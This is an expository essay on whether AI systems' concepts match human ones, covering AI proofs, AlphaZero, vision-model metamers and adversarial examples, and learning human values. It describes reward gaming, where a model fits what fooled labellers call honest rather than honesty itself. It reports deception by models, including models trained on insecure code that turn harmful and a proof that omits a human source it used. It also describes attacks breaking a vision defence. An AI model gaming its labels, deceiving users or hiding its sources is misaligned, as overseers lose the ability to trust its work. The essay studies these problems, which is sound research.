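Anyone can check that 8,051 = 83 × 97 by multiplying, but the check doesn't show how someone found the factors. One person might have tried the primes in turn, while another might have noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7).

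Proofs have the same limit when used as evidence about a model's concepts. An AI writing a proof for Lean or for human readers has to build every definition out of accepted ones, so the result will be a series of steps in human mathematical terms, whatever happened inside the model. The proof shows what the model could communicate, but not how it represented the problem or why it tried one approach before another.

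The written proof can even leave out how much the model took from people. Xie found that OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning for a proof about charged particles cites a closely related human work six times, while the finished paper never mentions that work. A mathematician who read only the paper might think the idea was more original than it was.

*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) distinguishes two things that people want from a proof: logical steps that a machine can check, and ideas that mathematicians can grasp and reuse. Proofs used to provide both, because nobody could write a very complicated proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. An AI can now write a proof that passes the check but doesn't contain the ideas in a form people can use, though the AI may still have such ideas itself.

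Proofs could provide more evidence on whether AI systems converge with one another. On the same day in November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that a certain function of a table of numbers takes too many additions and multiplications to compute efficiently. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the two proofs give different lower bounds on the size of the calculation, so the arguments must differ at least in detail. Comparing their main ideas would show whether two superhuman systems used the same approach, although both learned from much the same human mathematics.

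### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues taught with examples because they thought that describing AlphaZero's concepts might require new language. Been Kim, who worked on that study, also co-wrote *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025). The paper argues that people and machines have different concepts and that these concepts need new words. A good new word would be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to convey precise information.

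In a demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues used one new word to control the length of a language model's answers and another to get more varied answers. Both words convey a human idea to the machine. The demonstrations do not show that people can do the harder reverse, which is to find a concept that only the machine has and give people a word for it. The paper also assumes, without testing, that human and machine concepts differ.

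Mathematicians often coin words, as Xie's survey does when it calls the Unique Games device a "latent alphabet gadget". That name abbreviates a definition in existing terms. AlphaZero's concepts come with no such definition, so a name for one would have to get its meaning from examples, as the names of colours do.

### Refinement, cross-cutting or replacement

| Case | Closest description | What remains undecided |
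|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's mixed plans, partly learned by a grandmaster | cross-cutting, since they join ideas that chess teaching treats separately | whether AlphaZero groups positions this way or only weights known ideas differently |
| AlphaZero's play for space, not learned | known ideas with different weights | whether more examples would have helped |
| Unique Games code | an addition to human concepts | whether it leads to a new way of grouping problems |
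| Exponential Time refutation | refinement at most | how the models found it |
| Fluid equations | refinement of a human method | how much the AI contributed to the ideas |
| Generalized Riemann Hypothesis | undecided | nearly everything beyond the theories it draws on |

None of these cases clearly shows a system replacing human concepts with its own. AlphaZero still represents many human chess concepts, and a model that proves a human conjecture must represent the terms people used to state it. A model could still drop human distinctions that aren't needed for any question people ask, and neither kind of study would detect this.

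The proofs also do not rule out cross-cutting, because a concept can be defined in human terms and still group things as no person would. In the earlier plant example, people can easily define the group "carrot, parsnip, water hemlock and monkshood", although it mixes food with poison. A definition in Lean therefore shows that people can state a concept, but it doesn't show that they would have sorted problems by it.

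To tell whether a model's concepts refine mathematicians' concepts or cut across them, researchers would have to study the model as well as its output. They could apply the chess method to a mathematical model by comparing the lines of argument it pursued with those it dropped, and extracting the directions that separate them. Mathematicians could then sort the same problems by which approach they would try first, and researchers could compare the mathematicians' groups with the model's. For now, only the companies that built these models could run such a study.

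## Whether the agreement is enough for teaching human values

Someone teaching an AI what to value can show it only a few of the cases it will meet, and has to trust it to group the rest as a person would. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, mention an AI that learned to use the word "wolf" for the snow behind the wolves in its training pictures. Such a system gives the right answers until it sees a wolf on grass, and if it were told to protect wolves, it would learn to protect snow instead. Rane and colleagues argue that people and AI systems must therefore share concepts before anyone can hope to give an AI human values.

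### The hoped-for route

If AI models share human concepts, teaching them values might be fairly easy. A model would form concepts such as honesty and harm while learning about the world from a huge amount of data. People would then need only a modest number of labelled examples to show it which concept they mean. AI safety researchers sometimes call this "alignment by default".

Teaching a model human values from labelled examples takes more than broad agreement between its concepts and ours, because training favours whichever concept best fits the labels. Suppose people label 1,000 answers as honest or dishonest and are fooled by 20 of them. The concept of honesty fits 980 of the labels, while "what these people will call honest" fits all 1,000. A model that has both concepts would do better in training by using the second. The natural abstraction hypothesis allows for this, since a model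 that understands people well could easily have both.

A model can also have an accurate concept of honesty without aiming to be honest, as a fraudster does. Even if a model does aim to be honest, its concept must still match the human one when the model uses it to choose among a very large number of options.

### Agreement under optimisation

Suppose an AI has a million options and scores each by how good it seems. Its concept of "good" matches the human one for 99.9% of them. The AI considers the other 1,000 good, but people would consider them bad. If the AI picks an option at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking one of these. If these 1,000 have the highest scores and the AI searches all the options for the highest score, it will pick one of them.

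A partial search is also risky. If the AI examines n options at random and takes the best, the chance that it picks a mismatch is about 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

| Options examined | Chance of picking a mismatch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

The AI's concept is the same in every row. A system could therefore behave well in tests that offer it a few options but badly when it can consider thousands.

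A search for the highest-scoring option will reliably end on one that the AI misjudges only if the misjudged options score highest. If their scores are distributed like those of the other options, even a full search has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending on one. If the misjudged options are good ones that the AI wrongly rejects, the search passes over them and usually loses little. But a search for high scores tends to favour options that the AI overrates, so it is plausible that misjudged options will score highest.

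The search is also safe if every error is small. Suppose people would score the options from 0 to 100, and the AI's scores are never more than 1 point off. The AI's top choice is then at most 2 points worse than the best option, which happens when the AI overrates its choice by 1 and underrates the best option by 1. A 99.9% match gives no such guarantee, because the AI could overrate the other 0.1% of options by 90 points.

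People can reduce the risk by limiting the search. If the AI picks at random from its top 10,000 options, which include the 1,000 mismatches, the chance of a mismatch falls from 100% to 10%, but the AI will usually miss the best option.

Success in teaching values depends on how large an AI's worst errors are among the options it can reach. CKA, RSA and neighbour scores are averages, so they do not measure these errors. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, make a similar distinction for vision. Ordinary tests show whether a network agrees with people in most cases, but finding out whether it agrees in all cases requires actively searching for exceptions.

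### What searches find in vision models

Researchers have searched for images that fool classifiers for more than a decade. These images, called adversarial examples, contain changes that people barely notice but that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Kulveit, in *Convergent abstraction hypothesis*, describes pictures that people see as an apple but a network confidently classifies as a toaster. The problem can also arise when nobody is trying to fool the network. Kulveit adds that searching for the most apple-like image possible also leads networks away from what people would call an apple.

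Fort and Lakshminarayanan note that an attack designed for one network often fools others, including ones with different designs, but does not fool people to a comparable degree. Networks therefore share some mistakes that people do not make, as one would expect if convergence among models did not always lead to human concepts.

Other mismatches are specific to one network. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) recorded the internal numbers that a network produced at one layer for a photograph. They then adjusted an image of random noise until it produced nearly the same numbers at that layer, and called the result a model metamer. The network treats the two images as the same from that layer on.

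People sorted the metamers into 16 categories, such as kinds of animal and vehicle. They did well on metamers from early layers, but their accuracy fell close to chance on those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. The same drop occurred with all ten standard vision networks in the main experiments, with networks trained without labels, and with two networks that recognise speech. Four of the first five networks had ranked among the top eleven on a benchmark for predicting brain activity, so a high rank on that benchmark did not rule out the problem.

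When people could not recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually could not either. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has its own quirks on top of what the task requires. This fits Hebart's finding that the dimensions people cannot interpret are mostly ones that few models share. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) also reports that when the search for metamers switched between several networks every few steps, it could produce natural-looking, recognisable images even for late layers. What the networks shared was closer to human vision than any one network was alone.

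An AI developer could accept only options that several separately trained models rate highly. This should remove many mismatches with human concepts that are peculiar to one model, but not the ones that models share, such as adversarial examples that cause errors in many networks.

The metamers also do not show how common mismatches are. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a different search method to find images that a network's late layers represent as equivalent to an original photograph. These images differed more from the photograph than metamers do, yet other networks recognised them much more often than metamers. Unrecognisable metamers may be only a small part of the images a network represents as the same, although a small part was enough to cause a problem in the example with a million options.

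### Making networks see more like people

Training networks on correctly labelled adversarial examples can reduce the mismatch. Feather's team found that this training made the networks' metamers more recognisable to people, though metamers from late layers never became fully recognisable.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to imitate the eye, which sees an object at many distances and degrees of sharpness. They gave a network each picture at four resolutions at once, with added noise and jitter, and combined the predictions of several layers. In their tests, the best version trained without adversarial examples was about 72% accurate under a standard set of attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

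The attacks that still worked tended to make sense to people. One attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and reusing the white of the cloud as snow. Kulveit infers that learners given internet images will converge on human-like visual concepts if their design makes them consistent across scales, but may not otherwise.

The evidence for this turned out to be weaker than it looked. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the networks with the published code and attacked them harder. The method for combining predictions had hidden from the standard attacks which changes would fool the network. Zhang and colleagues designed their attacks on a copy without that method, then used them on the full network:

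| | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| no attack | 89% | 64% |
| standard attacks | 62% | 48% |
| stronger attacks | 11% | 14% |

Some of the successful attacks still made sense to people, such as changes that made a cat look more like a dog, but others did not. A network can therefore produce changes that make sense to people under one search and still have many mismatches that a better search would find. The same could be true of an AI's concept of harm, and the AI itself might run the better search.

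Models also differ from people when nobody is searching for mistakes. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared the errors of 31 vision models with those of people on pictures distorted in 14 ways, such as blur and low contrast. One of their measures, error consistency, asks whether two observers get the same pictures right and wrong more often than their accuracy alone would produce. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pictures by luck. If they actually agree on 84%, their error consistency is

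(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

Most models were more accurate than people on clear pictures. On distorted ones, people's errors matched each other better than the models' errors matched people's, and Xu and colleagues conclude that no model approaches the human level overall. Models trained on both pictures and text came closest most consistently. On mild distortions, several models nearly reached the human level on a second measure of whether two observers who are both wrong give the same wrong answer. The human baseline comes from only four people for each kind and strength of distortion.

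When people teach an AI human values, knowing where it will go wrong matters almost as much as knowing how often. They can give extra examples of the cases they find confusing, but they are less likely to think of cases that confuse only the AI.

### Whether "good" is a concept that any learner would find

An AI could share people's concepts of the things they care about without sharing their values. For example, it might have the same concepts of a child, a debt and a promise as people do, but be unable to tell whether a parent may break a promise to repay a debt in order to feed a child.

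Wentworth gives a probability of at least 85% that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the things people care about are natural abstractions. He is less certain about human values themselves, mainly because they vary so much between cultures.

Others are more optimistic. In *Dialogue*, a 2026 debate over whether there is a natural abstraction of good, the AI safety researcher davidad argues that language models grasped such an abstraction sometime between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. On this account, the most efficient way to become good at strategy turned out to involve learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent. The models still sometimes deceive users, which davidad compares to the mistakes a student who understands calculus makes in exams.

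Gabriel Alfour, the other participant, thinks that neither people nor models have found such an abstraction. Many different policies lead to good results, and Alfour sees no single idea at their centre. Models also give contradictory answers when the same question is phrased differently. Alfour thinks a real grasp of goodness should help settle hard questions, such as how to improve a constitution or what someone with unchecked power should do.

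The case for optimism rests largely on long conversations with models, which are hard for others to check, and davidad accepts that existing benchmarks capture the concept poorly. Davidad holds that even the best people only come close to this kind of goodness. A model that disagreed with people might therefore be correcting them or might be wrong, and the disagreement alone would not show which. The two participants also disagreed about the moral weight of early abortion, so on some questions there is no single human boundary for a model to match.

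Some indirect evidence suggests that models have a broad concept of good and bad conduct. Researchers have found that models trained only to write insecure code can also start to give harmful advice and deceive people. A model that had learned each kind of misconduct separately would probably not generalize this way. But the finding doesn't show where the model's boundary between good and bad lies.

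The opposing view is that the concept of "good" depends on what kind of animal people are. One commenter on Kulveit's essay points to research that traces moral instincts to life as an intelligent primate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. Different human cultures would then share the concept, but an intelligent species descended from social insects might not. Another replies that instincts determine what people want, while concepts determine how they sort things. For example, people have concepts of both selfishness and selflessness, though they are neither wholly selfish nor wholly selfless. A third thinks "good" is probably not a natural abstraction in general but might be one for a learner that has to predict people.

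Language models learn from what people write, so they could learn the concept even if it depends on human biology. Kulveit worries that a model's version may match ours in very many cases but differ when the model optimises hard. This could happen if learners find the concept only under a narrow range of conditions, and it would make further training by trial and error, and handing decisions over to AI, much riskier. If the concept is instead natural in a strong sense, a capable model that learns from human data may come close enough to it. Kulveit does not claim to know which is true.

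### Moral categories inside language models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for five kinds of moral concern inside 14 language models: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The list comes from moral foundations theory, an account of human moral psychology. To get a direction for each concern, they took a model's average vector for short scenarios about that concern and subtracted its average vector for other scenarios.

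Yu and colleagues then measured how far the vectors for Reddit posts pointed in each direction. People had labelled the posts by moral concern, but the models saw only the text. The models separated the concerns much as the human labels did. This structure was present before companies trained the models as assistants, and that training changed only parts of it. When they pushed a model's vectors along one of the directions, its moral judgments shifted in the expected way, so the models both represent these distinctions and use them.

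This is good evidence that language models learn human moral categories from text. However, the search started from a human list, so it could easily have missed categories that the models have and humans don't. The categories also identify which moral concern a case raises without settling what someone should do about it. Two people can agree that a case is about loyalty and disagree about whether the person in it should have been loyal.

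### Matching concepts before values

An AI can also misread values when its concepts are better than a person's. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) studies systems that infer what people want from what they do. These systems usually assume that people understand their surroundings and plan well.

In the paper's example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only through a building that she wrongly thinks is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. A system that assumes she knows the building is unlocked concludes that she prefers fast food.

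Suppose an observer starts out thinking that Alice is equally likely to prefer either place, and equally likely to know or not know about the building. If she prefers fast food, she will certainly go to the restaurant. If she prefers the bakery, she will go to the restaurant only if she doesn't know, which has a probability of ½. After seeing her go there, the observer should put the probability that she prefers the bakery at

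½ / (½ + 1) = ⅓.

The system that assumes Alice knows would put it at 0. If she later walks past a fast-food restaurant to a bakery on an open street, the observer can work out both what she likes and what she had missed.

Rane and colleagues tested this idea in simulated mazes with shortcuts that some walkers didn't notice. In one set of three mazes, a walker reached the preferred goal only once, because the other two required a shortcut the walker hadn't noticed. The standard system confidently inferred the wrong preference, while a system that also inferred what the walker had noticed inferred the right one. When 100 people watched the same routes, their judgments were much closer to the second system's.

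The AI's map in this example differs from Alice's only in dividing her single category of "building" into locked and unlocked buildings. Even so, the AI can misread what people want unless it also tracks the concepts they use.

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether an AI learns human values more easily if it judges similarity as people do. A robot scolded for stealing sweets, for example, should also avoid similar wrongs. In the simplest version of their method, the robot predicts the score for a new action by multiplying the score it received for the old one by the similarity between the two. If stealing sweets scored −10 and the robot rates taking a wallet as 0.8 similar, it expects −8 for taking the wallet. If it rates the similarity at 0.1, it expects −1 and may have to take the wallet to learn how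 bad that is.

The experiment used 50 short descriptions of actions that people had rated for morality. Simulated learners used similarity structures from 20 language models. Each learner made 1,000 choices among 25 actions, receiving a human rating after each, and then chose among the other 25 without feedback. Learners with more human-like similarity structures chose fewer actions that people considered immoral, both while learning and afterwards. The result held for most of ten values, including honesty and fairness. The exception was the difficulty of an action, for which more human-like similarity structures did not significantly help learners with new actions.

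In a separate simulation, Wynn and colleagues gradually corrupted the learner's similarity structure. Below a certain level of agreement, the learner did worse than one that ignored similarity altogether, because it confidently extended each lesson to the wrong cases.

Wynn and colleagues describe human-like representations as helpful but not sufficient for learning values. Their learners chose among at most 25 actions at a time, so the experiments were very unlikely to reveal a mismatch that occurs once in a thousand cases. The ratings also came only from English speakers in the United States.

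A harder test would apply the searches used on vision models to values. Researchers could have one AI search for descriptions of actions that another model rates as kind as possible, then ask people from several cultures whether the actions are kind. If people still agreed with the ratings after a long search, that would be much stronger evidence that the model shares their concept than agreement on ordinary cases. If they disagreed, researchers could check whether other models also rated the actions highly. Comparing models only with each other would miss any difference from the human concept that they all share.
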